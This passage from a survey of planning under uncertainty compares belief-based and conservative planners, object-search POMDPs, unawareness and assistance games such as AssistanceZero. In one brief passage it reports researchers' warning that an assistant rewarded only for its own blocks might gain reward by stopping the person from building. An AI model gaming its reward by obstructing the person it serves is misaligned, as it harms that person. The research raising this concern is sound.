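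This study provides little evidence about planning with a belief, because neither strategy keeps one. The aggressive planner relies on a single guess about the whole map, much as most-likely-state planning does. If a route depends on three independent connections, each with an 83% chance of existing, the route exists 57% of the time. A planner with a belief could compare the risk that the route doesn't exist with the risks of other routes.

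The language models also treated likely connections almost as facts. When Gemini-3-Flash wrote formal descriptions, failures that contradicted known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem with the statistics. It sometimes restored a probable connection after observing that it was missing. A proper belief update would have reduced that connection's probability to zero.

The design favours the aggressive planners. Only they received the statistics, so the 40% saving combines the benefits of extra information and of planning further ahead. A cautious agent could have used the same statistics to decide which room to explore first without assuming that any of them held. Huang and colleagues left out such an agent because they count this use of the statistics as a form of commitment, though they acknowledge that it would help to separate the two effects. That agent would also have been the closest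 thing to a belief-based planner that the experiment could have included.

The statistics were also guaranteed to be accurate, because the researchers calculated them from the same 100 test problems. They did not try wrong or outdated statistics. With those, a planner that treats an 86% chance as certain would probably do worse than these results suggest.

Huang and colleagues also tested planners that start by guessing and become conservative after a set number of failures. When the language model wrote its own actions, these planners failed less often than pure guessing and used nearly as few calls. With formal descriptions, they balanced failures and calls reasonably well for two of the three language models. The third, DeepSeek-Flash, failed more often than with either original strategy, mainly because it lost track of which room the agent was in.

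### A symbolic belief against vision-language planners

*Seeing is Believing* comes closer to testing a belief directly. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, labels each fact as true, false or unknown. A classical planner then chooses the actions, including when to look, using the same optimistic replanning as Bonet and Geffner's method.

The other planners used the same type of model but had no explicit way to represent an unknown fact. They did receive the history of observations, so they could in principle work out what they had not yet seen. The researchers ran each method ten times on each task, using photographs in place of a physical environment:

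| Method | Move cups, nothing hidden | Clear out a drawer | Find and discard empty boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model chooses the actions | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision-language model describes the scene, language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Vision-language model labels facts, language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision-language model labels facts as true, false or unknown, classical planner plans | 100% | 80% | 70% |

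The last task takes at least 14 steps because the boxes are sealed and the robot has to fetch and weigh them. The gap in success on this task is far too large to be chance, even with only ten runs.

But the methods in the last two rows differ in how they plan as well as in the belief. The classical planner searches systematically through action descriptions that people wrote by hand. The language model received the same descriptions but planned without such a search. On the cup task, where there was nothing to find out, the classical planner took the shortest route every time, while the others took unnecessary steps. Some of its advantage therefore comes from better planning. A classical planner without the "unknown" label would have shown how much, but the researchers did not test one.

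The language-model planners all used GPT-4o without examples, and newer models might do better. The belief-based planner also has weaknesses, because it assumes that every observation is correct and never changes a known fact back to unknown. The paper shows the system working on a real robot but does not test the other methods there.

### What tips the balance

Which family does better depends mostly on how bad a mistake is. In the Coin Collector results for planners that write their own actions, guessing with accurate statistics saves 1.8 model calls per problem but adds 1.5 failed attempts. Guessing is therefore better only if a failure is less bad than about 1.2 extra model calls, not counting the call that produced the failed plan. Without the statistics, the limit drops to a fifth of a call. Failures do little harm in the simulator, because a rejected move leaves the agent where it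 was. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing for tasks such as browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and caution for running a laboratory procedure, but they have not tested either case.

An agent also needs to be more confident when it can't undo a mistake. The driver who could turn back needed the side street to be clear only 37.5% of the time. If the street is one-way and a blockage makes the trip last an hour, it must be clear more than 80% of the time. The adaptive driver then does no better than one following a fixed policy, because it learns of the blockage too late to act on it. Ni and colleagues likewise suggest putting penalties back into NEUBAY where safety is critical.

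An agent that keeps a belief can also do badly if the probabilities it starts from are wrong. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem finds a note that says the prize is on the left, and believes that such notes are right 90% of the time. By its estimate, opening the left door at once earns 7 on average and looking first earns 6.6, so it opens the door, just as an agent that takes the note as fact would. If such notes are actually right only 60% of the time, both agents lose 2 on average, while an agent that ignores the note and looks as usual earns 4.52.

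Keeping a belief helps when the prior is correct but weaker. An agent that knows the notes are right 80% of the time looks first and earns 5.8 on average. An agent that takes the note as fact opens the left door and earns 4.

Finally, the agent must be able to learn something useful and have time to act on it. Trying an unfamiliar slot machine makes sense with a hundred plays left but not on the last play, unless the machine already looks better. The agent must also allow that the unfamiliar option could be good. If none of a driver's models contains a fast side street, the driver has no reason to look for one. Ghosh and colleagues expect no gain from adaptation if the driving data contain no trips on side streets. Ni and colleagues' agent did gain from a machine that was missing from its data, because its models predicted different payouts for that machine.

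## Why do objects missing from the model defeat both families?

Neither a better belief nor more caution helps a driver whose models contain no fast side street, because both work only with possibilities already in the model. Several methods can handle an object the agent has never seen, as long as the designer has described its kind in advance, so Fang and colleagues' conclusion that neither family applies to unseen objects is too broad. An object or property for which the model has no variable is harder to handle.

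### Unknown places and missing variables

A robot can keep a belief about where a mug is, and if it finds another mug, it can copy its template for mugs. But it has no template for a property its model leaves out, such as temperature.

Sharma and colleagues also describe a robot that packs items into as few boxes as possible. It must not stack anything on a fragile item, but its model has no variable for fragility. A human teacher packs three items in eight actions, stacking two in one box and opening another for the third. The robot's model allows all three to be stacked in one box in seven actions, so the robot chooses the shorter plan and puts the third item on top of a fragile one.

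Conservative planning doesn't prevent this mistake. In the robot's model, stacking requires that the robot is holding an item, the box is open and another item is on top of the pile. The robot can verify that all three conditions are true, so even a planner that acts only on verified facts would go ahead. Its list of conditions is incomplete in the same way as a belief-based planner's list of states.

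### Why evidence cannot add a hypothesis

Both planners make the closed-world assumption, which is that the model already lists every object and fact that matters. For an agent with a belief, the consequences follow from Bayes' rule:

1. A belief update reweights the listed hypotheses and rescales them to add up to 1, so it only moves probability among them.
2. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. An unlisted hypothesis doesn't even have a number to multiply.
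3. If the truth is not on the list, the listed hypotheses still share all the probability. The one that fits the evidence least badly gains from the others, and the agent can become almost certain of it.

This argument applies to facts that stay fixed, such as the position of the prize. If the world can change, a state's probability can rise from zero, but only if the agent's model lists that state and allows the world to move into it.

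The rescaling in step 1 also discards information that could show the model is wrong. The total before rescaling is the probability of the latest observation under the agent's whole model, and a long run of unusually small totals suggests that every hypothesis is wrong. The belief doesn't contain these totals. An agent could record them separately, but it would learn only that something was missing, not what it was.

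### A hatch in the two-door problem

Suppose the prize in the two-door problem is behind a hatch in the floor, and the agent's model does not include the hatch. Opening either door now gives −20, and each look points to a door at random. The agent still assumes that the prize is behind one of the doors and that its looks are 85% accurate.

The agent follows its usual policy of looking until one door has a lead of two. With random answers, this takes four looks on average, compared with 2.7 in the original problem. It then opens a door that it is 97% sure of and loses 20. Its average total is −16.8, although it expected to earn 4.52.

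One remedy is to reserve some probability for "neither door". Suppose that the agent gives this hypothesis 0.1 and each door 0.45, and assumes that looks name a door at random if neither is right. Two looks that both name the left door change its belief as follows:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of seeing "left" twice | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.45 | 0.7225 | 0.3251 | 0.902 |
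| Right door | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.0101 | 0.028 |
| Neither door | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.069 |

Opening the left door still seems worth 7.07, more than the agent expects from another look, so it opens the door. The two looks made "neither door" less likely, because accurate looks agree more often than random ones do.

Contradictory looks have the opposite effect. One contradictory pair raises the probability of "neither door" to 0.18, and two pairs raise it to 0.30, at which point the agent does best to wait. But random looks agree half the time, so the agent still opens a wrong door in three cases out of four. The average totals are:

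| Agent | Prize behind a door | Prize behind the hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over the two doors only | 4.52 | −16.8 |
| Belief with 10% on "neither door" | 4.33 | −14.1 |
| Belief with 30% on "neither door" | 0 | 0 |
| Opens only verified doors | 0 | 0 |

A reserve of 10% reduces the agent's reward only slightly when the prize is behind a door, but it gives only slight protection when it isn't. With a reserve above about 26%, the agent waits from the start, like the agent that opens only verified doors. Both agents avoid losses but never find the hatch. They are safe only because waiting is harmless here and all the danger comes from actions in the model.

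The designer also has to decide what the reserved hypothesis predicts, because "something else is going on" doesn't predict anything by itself. The agent could update it only because the example specified what the looks would show if neither door were right. Even an agent that became certain of "neither door" would still wait forever, because its model has no action for opening a hatch.

### A fixed list of objects

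Robots that search for household objects need a belief about many things at once. Wandzel, Oh and colleagues organise this belief by object in *Multi-Object Search using Object-Oriented POMDPs*. The designer lists classes, such as mugs and keys, and gives each class attributes, each with a set of possible values. Every object belongs to a class, and the hidden state is the attribute values of all the objects.

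The main benefit is a smaller belief. With eight objects and 500 possible locations, a belief over every combination needs about 4 × 10^21 probabilities. Wandzel and colleagues assume that the objects' locations are independent, so the robot can keep a separate belief for each object, with 4,000 probabilities in all. The robot can also update each belief exactly instead of relying on particles. Wandzel and colleagues note that adding new particles to an ordinary filter doesn't help once the belief no longer includes the true state.

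The robot can also take advice. If a person says that the mugs are in the kitchen, the robot moves most of the probability for mugs there but leaves a fraction ψ for everywhere else, in case the person is wrong or the robot misunderstood. In a grid of 900 squares with a kitchen of 100, setting ψ to 0.1 gives each kitchen square a probability of 0.009 and every other square 0.000125. If ψ were zero, every square in the library would have a probability of zero, and no later sighting of a mug there could raise it.

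This protects the robot against a wrong location but not against an incomplete list, since Wandzel and colleagues fix the set of objects in advance and assume the robot knows how many there are. Their sensor model allows for false detections, in which something other than the listed mug triggers the mug detector, and the robot would presumably treat an unlisted mug as a false detection. *Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments* (Zheng, Bayazit and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to a drone that looks for cars in a city using directions such as "behind the ticket booth", but the drone also starts with a list of its targets.

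### Adding objects as the robot finds them

A planner can work without a fixed list of objects by extending its state whenever the robot detects a new one. *POMDP Planning for Object Search in Partially Unknown Environment* (Chen and Kurniawati, 2023) does this with a method called GPOMCP. A robot searches furniture for one target, such as a snack box, among an unknown number of other objects that may block its view. When it detects a new object with a set of possible states Δ*S*, the state space grows from *S* to *S* × Δ*S*.

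Each new object would normally force the planner to discard its search tree and start again. GPOMCP instead keeps the branch that matches what has happened so far, adds the new object to the simulated states stored there, and continues the search. The old value estimates ignore some effects of the new object. Chen and Kurniawati prove that, as long as the resulting error doesn't change which action looks best, it is at most δγ*R*max/(1 − γ), where δ measures how much the approximate belief differs from the correct one. With their settings, a δ of 0.01 allows an error of up to 9,000, compared with a reward of 100,000 for finding the target.

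Before the robot has detected anything, its state contains no objects and it has no reason to look anywhere in particular. Chen and Kurniawati therefore add a "guessed target", a placeholder for the snack box with a belief about its position. Looking at an empty part of a table lowers the probability there and makes the robot search elsewhere. The table gives the share of 20 simulated runs that succeeded within 50 steps, and the average number of steps:

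| Scene | POMCP | POMCP with guessed target | GPOMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 objects, 1 surface | 90%, 13.5 | 100%, 7.2 | 100%, 7.4 |
| 6 objects, 2 surfaces | 65%, 29.2 | 95%, 23.2 | 100%, 17.4 |
| 7 objects ("Hidden") | 100%, 20.1 | 100%, 19.4 | 100%, 15.3 |
| 7 objects ("Covered") | 65%, 38.3 | 80%, 32.3 | 95%, 26.7 |

The placeholder accounts for much of the improvement in success. Keeping the search tree seems to save steps in the harder scenes, but with 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs. Every action also succeeded in the simulator, which would not happen with a real robot arm.

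The robot describes every object with the same 20 numbers, which cover its position, orientation, size, status, whether the robot can move it and how much it looks like the target. GPOMCP can therefore add any number of objects but no new properties. If one of the obstacles were a pan of hot oil, the robot would represent it as a movable object of a certain size. In *POMDP-based object search with growing state space and hybrid action domain*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to continuous actions and test it on real robots in offices. They report faster and more reliable searches than with planners based on language models, but they keep the same 20 numbers.

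In *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues, 2021), a robot starts with no objects in its model. Its goals, such as "some apple is in some box", don't name a particular apple or box. The robot runs a classical planner on the objects found so far. If there is no plan, it goes to a random reachable spot and adds whatever objects it sees. It can also merge two entries that turn out to be the same object and delete an entry for an object that never existed. Each time it plans, the robot makes the closed-world assumption that its current list is complete, and it drops that assumption when planning fails.

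### Planning only with what the robot has observed

Merlin, Parr and colleagues, in *Robot Task Planning Under Local Observability*, turn a similar loop into a formal model, the locally observable MDP. They make four assumptions:

- The robot's sensors work only within a certain range.
- The sensors need a clear line of sight.
- The robot has one routine that searches for an object and another that examines nearby objects until it knows their properties almost for certain.
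- The robot can change an object only while observing it, and nobody else moves anything.

Under these assumptions, an object the robot has examined never becomes uncertain again. The robot can therefore plan as in an ordinary MDP, using only the objects it has examined. If it finds no plan, it chooses an unseen object that might help, searches for it, adds the first new object it encounters to its model, and plans again.

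Merlin and colleagues let a robot plan without knowing which objects exist. They replace the list of unseen objects with a list of classes, in which "mug" stands for whichever mug the robot would find first. The robot removes a class only when it is certain that no unseen examples remain.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that makes a peanut butter and jelly sandwich from ingredients in closed cupboards, where other objects may be in the way. Each method had five minutes per attempt:

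| Method | 10 objects, 5 cupboards | 15 objects, 10 cupboards |
|---|---|---|
| Object-oriented POMDP planner | 14% solved | 0% solved |
| Classical planner that knows where everything is | 100%, 8.3 seconds | 53%, 164 seconds |
| Locally observable MDP, random search order | 100%, 3.9 seconds | 93%, 79 seconds |

The robot that had to search did better than the planner with full information. Merlin and colleagues suggest that the robot often finished before it had seen all the useless objects, so it had fewer of them to plan around than the full-information planner, which had to consider every one.

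The comparison with the POMDP planner is less favourable to the new method than it looks. Opening a cupboard in this task reveals its contents perfectly, so a planner that allows for unreliable observations does a lot of computation for no benefit. In the two-door problem, where the agent can never be certain however many times it observes, the assumptions of a locally observable MDP would not hold exactly.

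### Beliefs about how many objects exist

These planners add an object to the model once the robot has detected it, but an agent may also need to reason about objects it hasn't detected. In *Searching for Physical Objects in Partially Known Environments* (Nie, Wong and Kaelbling, 2016), a robot samples possible arrangements of a container's hidden contents, given the objects it has already seen and the space available, so that it can judge whether the container is worth opening.

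Open-universe probability models generalise this idea. Milch and co-authors published BLOG, an early language for writing such models, in 2005. The designer specifies probabilities for the number of objects of each type and for their properties. If every number has some probability, however small, no number of cups can surprise the agent the way the hatch does.

These models also handle uncertainty about identity. Suppose a robot sees a white cup in the kitchen and later sees a white cup in the hall. It initially considers one cup and two cups equally likely. If there is only one, somebody must have carried it to the hall, which has a 5% probability. If there are two, there is a 20% probability that the other one would be in the hall. The robot should then be 80% sure that there are two cups. Real problems involve far more combinations, and in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*,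 Arora, Braz and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that general-purpose inference is much less efficient for these models than for more restricted ones.

In an open universe, a policy written in advance also has no name for an object the agent hasn't met yet, so it can't include an instruction to pick that object up. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) combines open-universe models with POMDPs and adapts a point-based solver to the combined models. According to the paper, earlier methods could not represent or solve a case as simple as seeing a new object and picking it up.

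Braun and Möller (2020), in *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, explain why an unknown set of objects is also a problem for fast inference methods. These methods save time by treating similar individuals as a group, which requires knowing the group's size, such as the number of people who might be sick in an epidemic. Some work on databases avoids the problem by capping the number of individuals, which makes any larger number impossible.

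An object can also enter a belief because somebody mentions it. In *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization*, the belief starts with entries only for the objects the robot knows about. If a person says two unfamiliar objects are next to each other, the robot adds a joint belief about their locations. When it later learns exactly where one of them is, it can split the joint belief into separate ones, which keeps the calculations manageable.

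All these methods relax the list of objects, but they still rely on other information from the designer:

| Method | What the agent need not know | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wandzel and colleagues | Where the objects are | Every object, its class and its attributes |
| Chen and Kurniawati | How many obstacles there are, and where | The 20-number format, a map of the furniture and photos of the target |
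| Lamanna and colleagues | Which objects exist | Properties, the effects of actions and trained detectors |
| Merlin and colleagues | Which objects exist | Classes, attributes, the effects of actions and reliable sensing |
| Srivastava and colleagues | How many objects exist, and which sightings match | Types, properties and probabilities for the number of objects |

So Fang and colleagues are wrong about unseen objects of known kinds. Both families contain counterexamples, since Merlin and colleagues' robot can plan with observed objects and no probabilities, while Srivastava and colleagues' agent keeps a belief. The unseen objects in Fang and colleagues' own method are also of known kinds, because of its templates. Their claim is much stronger for properties like heat and fragility, because none of the methods in the table can add a property that the designer left out.

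### Hidden states without names

An agent may not need a concept of temperature if it can notice that two situations that look alike turn out differently. *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009) proposed a model that doesn't require knowing the number of hidden states. It allows for infinitely many, assumes that the agent visits more of them as it explores, and explicitly models only those the agent has visited.

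The method belongs to Bayesian nonparametrics, in which the number of parts in a model can grow with the data. In the simplest prior of this kind, the probability that the next item belongs to a new category is α/(*n* + α) after *n* items, where the designer chooses α. With α = 1, this is 10% after nine items and 1% after 99. The probability never reaches zero, so the agent always gives some probability to a state it hasn't encountered.

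In principle, this could help the robot that delivers parts from the 3D printer. Suppose parts delivered within a minute of printing usually lead to a penalty, but later deliveries do not. The robot could represent this pattern with two hidden states that look the same and learn that waiting tends to move a part from one to the other. It would then act as though its model included heat, even though no state would be labelled that way.

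The robot would have to hand over several hot parts before it learned this. It could not learn it if a part's being hot or cool never affected anything the robot could observe, including its rewards. It also needs to know what actions are available. In the hatch example, such an agent could discover over many episodes that both doors are sometimes wrong, but not how to open the hatch.

The argument about zero priors doesn't apply directly to a recurrent network trained for reward either, since the network keeps no list of hypotheses. It can learn to remember how long ago a part left the printer if this affected the reward during training. Otherwise, nothing in its training would lead it to keep that information, so its training limits what it remembers much as a list of states limits what a belief can represent.

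### Actions nobody has discovered

The agent with unawareness from Halpern and colleagues can discover new actions because it has an "explore" action. The question is whether exploring will eventually find what the agent needs. Let *D*(1, *t*) be the probability that attempt *t* succeeds when one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum

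*D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + …

is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this whenever the missing actions could beat everything the agent already knows. (A problem with only one state needs a slightly different condition if several actions are missing.)

The sum can be finite even if every attempt has some chance of success. In one of their examples, attempt *t* succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1)². The chance that the first *t* attempts all fail is then (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt and 55% after ten, and never falls below 50%. The table compares this with three other patterns:

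| Chance that attempt *t* succeeds | Attempts for a 90% chance of discovery | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 45 | 90 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 9 | 99 |
| ln(1 + 1/*t*)/(1 + ln(*t* + 1)) | About 8,100 | About 10^43 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | Never | Never |

The sum is infinite in the first three rows, but in the third it grows so slowly that the guarantee has little practical use. Halpern and colleagues show that with growth this slow, the time needed rises exponentially as the required certainty increases.

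Knowing what the missing action is worth doesn't change the result. They give the example of a mathematician who wants to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. She may know exactly how valuable a proof would be and still not know what to write.

When the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX learns to act almost optimally. It builds on the earlier algorithm RMAX, which assumes every insufficiently tested action earns the largest possible reward, giving the agent a reason to test it. URMAX also explores in each state until the discovery probabilities for its attempts add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a δ of 5% and a 5% chance of discovery per attempt, this means 134 attempts in each state.

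URMAX can run without being given the number of states or actions, or the maximum reward. It starts with low estimates and raises them. But it does need the discovery probabilities, which seem hard for a designer to estimate without some idea of what is missing. Halpern and colleagues have a good answer for problems where the designer understands the space of potential actions. A helicopter has a limited range of control settings, so a designer can divide them into a finite number of combinations and let the agent test these at random. The chance of finding a useful one then stays constant, and the agent can learn in polynomial time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) applies the same framework to a humanoid robot that learns to walk by itself. But a designer who doesn't know about a hatch in the floor has no such list of combinations for the agent to try.

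The guarantee also concerns average reward over a very long run, where the attempts spent exploring eventually stop mattering. They matter a great deal to the two-door agent because its discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent is certain that neither door is right and can search the room for a reward of −1. If each search finds the hatch with probability *d*, and the agent can open the hatch at the next step for a reward of 10, one search is worth −1 + 9*d*. The agent should therefore search only if *d* is above 1/9 and otherwise wait, even though it knows there is a prize somewhere.

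An expert's advice can shorten the search. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* guarantees that an agent that starts out unaware of factors critical to success will still converge to near-optimal behaviour, but the guarantee relies on an expert's help as well as the agent's own exploration. The agent learns faster if it keeps what it knows each time it discovers a new possibility.

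## Why is an unknown goal harder than a hidden state?

An agent can treat an unknown goal as one more hidden state and keep a belief about what a person wants. But the goal is usually harder to learn because the agent has no sensor for it. The agent has to infer the goal from what the person does or says, which takes a model of the person as well as a model of the world. It can infer only goals that its model includes.

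### Where the goal is and what the goal is

"Unknown goal" can mean two different things. In the four-square corridor, the agent doesn't know where it is in relation to the goal, but it sees the goal when it arrives. In the two-door problem, the agent doesn't know where the prize is, but it finds out by opening a door. In both cases, the agent knows what counts as success and will recognise it.

A household robot whose owner asks for "the usual, please" could make an excellent cup of tea and never find out that the owner wanted coffee. During training, a program written by the designer calculates the reward after every action, but no such program runs in the owner's kitchen. If the robot did receive the owner's satisfaction as a number, it could learn by trial and error, as an agent does with an unfamiliar slot machine.

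### The goal as a hidden variable

An assistance game models this situation with a person and an assistant who share one reward function. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write the reward as *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the assistant's and θ describes the goal. At the start, θ is drawn from a known distribution, and only the person sees it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the idea to Fern and co-authors (2014), who called such problems hidden-goal MDPs, and to Hadfield-Menell and co-authors (2016), who called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

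If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state includes θ, which never changes, and the person's actions serve as observations. After seeing the person take action *a* in state *s*, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

*b′*(θ) = π(*a* | *s*, θ) *b*(θ) / Σ π(*a* | *s*, θ′) *b*(θ′), summed over the possible goals θ′.

Here π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would take action *a* in state *s*. It replaces the observation function *O*. *NOPA* (2023) uses the same structure for a helper in the home, which observes the whole state except the other agent's goal. The helper's expected reward is the probability that the current state satisfies the goal, minus a penalty for its own action.

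The person's policy is much harder to specify than a camera's accuracy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the belief update depends on the whole policy, not only on the observed action, because what an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with another goal.

Assistance games handle an unknown goal by planning with a belief about it, which contradicts Fang and colleagues' claim that neither family of methods applies to unknown goals. Fang and colleagues' own method also needs the range of possible goals in advance, because it describes each candidate reward function by a vector with a fixed number of entries.

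### The two-door problem with an unknown wish

Suppose the agent knows that the prize is behind the left door but not what the person wants. Opening that door is worth 10 if the person wants the prize and −20 if the person wants both doors left shut, and the two are equally likely. The agent can also ask the person for a penalty of 1, and the person answers truthfully.

| Plan | If the person wants the prize | If the person wants the doors shut | Average |
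|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Look, then open the left door | 8 | −19 | −5.5 |
| Leave the doors shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do what the person wants | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |

Looking was valuable in the original problem because what the agent saw depended on where the prize was. Now the agent learns nothing new by looking, so its belief about the person's goal stays at 50–50 however many times it looks.

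If the agent gives probability *q* to the person wanting the prize, opening is worth 30*q* − 20, asking is worth 9*q* − 1, and leaving the doors shut is worth 0. The agent should therefore ask when *q* is between about 11% and 90%. A robust planner that considers both goals possible never asks, because the worst result of asking is −1, which is lower than the 0 it gets by leaving the doors shut.

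QMDP scores waiting at 4.5 and asking at 3.5, so it waits forever, as it did in the original problem. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) nevertheless finds QMDP useful for helping a person whose goal becomes clearer as they act. The paper compares QMDP with a method that draws one goal at random from the belief and follows the best policy for it. QMDP is safer when the fastest route to the most likely goal makes another goal unreachable, because it keeps both goals within reach. But in one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, QMDP failed and the random method sometimes helped.

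The agent may also learn from the person's behaviour without asking, but it can observe the behaviour correctly and still misjudge the reason for it. Suppose it believes that 60% of people who want the prize walk up to the left door, but only 10% of those who want the doors shut do. If the person walks up to the door, *q* rises to 86% and opening seems worth 5.7. But if half of the people who want the doors shut actually go over to check that they are, the correct value of *q* is 55%, and opening loses 3.6 on average.

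### AssistanceZero

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has about 10^400. In their game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and there are ten block types, including air. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

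Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the standard algorithm that also failed to learn the Scavenger task. Placing a block increases the expected reward only if the chance that it is right exceeds one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building.

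Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A recurrent network reads the history and produces four outputs:

- A probability for each block type at each position in the finished house.
- A prediction of the person's next action.
- A probability for each action the assistant might take.
- An estimate of the future reward.

The assistant plans with a tree search similar to POMCP. In each simulated step, it draws the person's next action from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the predicted houses. The network learns to predict the house by training on episodes where the true plan is available, much as Wang and colleagues use the true state to train a belief.

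The table shows how the assistants performed with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes, using houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did equally well with search switched off after training, so the extra computation per move doesn't explain its lead. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing useful. This fits the theory, since an assistant with no record of the person's past actions cannot use them to narrow down the person's plan.

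The assistants' performance depended heavily on the simulated person they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human behaviour, based partly on recordings of five people building houses. Models trained only to earn reward were far too efficient, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with these models did worst overall. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of the recordings. These models predicted people's actions fairly well and built at about the same speed as people.

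Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper at 1.7, and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

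This is good evidence that a belief about goals can work with far more goals than anyone could list. But the assistant never has to infer what form the goal takes, because success always means matching a plan made of blocks. It also trained only on houses. A participant who wanted to build the roof personally would have had a goal that no arrangement of blocks can express.

### When the true goal is not on the list

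*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person corrects it by pushing. The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and changes the weights after each push. In one example, the person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also moves the cup closer to the table, so the robot concludes that the person wants the cup kept low.

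Keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that looks at two doors cannot reveal a hatch.

The remedy is to check whether any listed goal explains the push well. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the push it felt:

β = *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u**‖²))

Here *u* is the actual push, *u** is the gentlest equivalent push and *k* is the number of joints the robot controls. Suppose the arm has seven joints and the gentlest push that would have lowered the cup as much is a downward push of strength 2. If the person pushed with strength 2.2, β is about 4, so the person probably meant to lower the cup. If the person pushed mostly sideways with strength 10, β is about 0.04. A person is unlikely to lower a cup that way, so the push was probably meant to do something else. The robot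 learns fully from pushes it considers relevant and hardly at all from the rest.

Twelve people tested this method on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct, the method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than ordinary learning did. It made no significant difference when the robot had the right feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a misunderstood push prevents unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

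*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a joint belief over the goal and β. In its model, the probability of a person's input is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the goal, so the person acts at random when β = 0 and almost perfectly when β is very large. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal on the list, the robot flags that none of them explains the input well.

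In one test, a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, again a feature missing from the robot's model. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over the listed goals, with β at its lowest values. When a real person demonstrated a listed goal slightly clumsily, the robot still gave the correct goal the highest probability, though with less confidence than after a perfect demonstration.

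Bobu and colleagues suggest that, after raising the flag, the robot could stop and ask for clarification when it is working jointly with a person, or discard the correction and carry on when it is doing a task for someone. The second option seems risky, because the robot would ignore people when they are trying to tell it about something its designer forgot.

If a person's goal is missing from the robot's list but a listed goal explains their input fairly well, the robot may mistake the mismatch for ordinary clumsiness. A longer list makes this more likely because any single push is more likely to fit one of the wrong goals. The robot then needs many varied corrections before it can tell that no listed goal fits them all.

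### Penalising side effects

A conservative agent can try to do little damage without finding out what the person wants. Attainable utility preservation is a method of this kind. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. In its basic form, the penalised reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|,

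where *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not include the person's true goal. The hope is that an action that destroys something people value will usually also change what the agent could achieve for other purposes.

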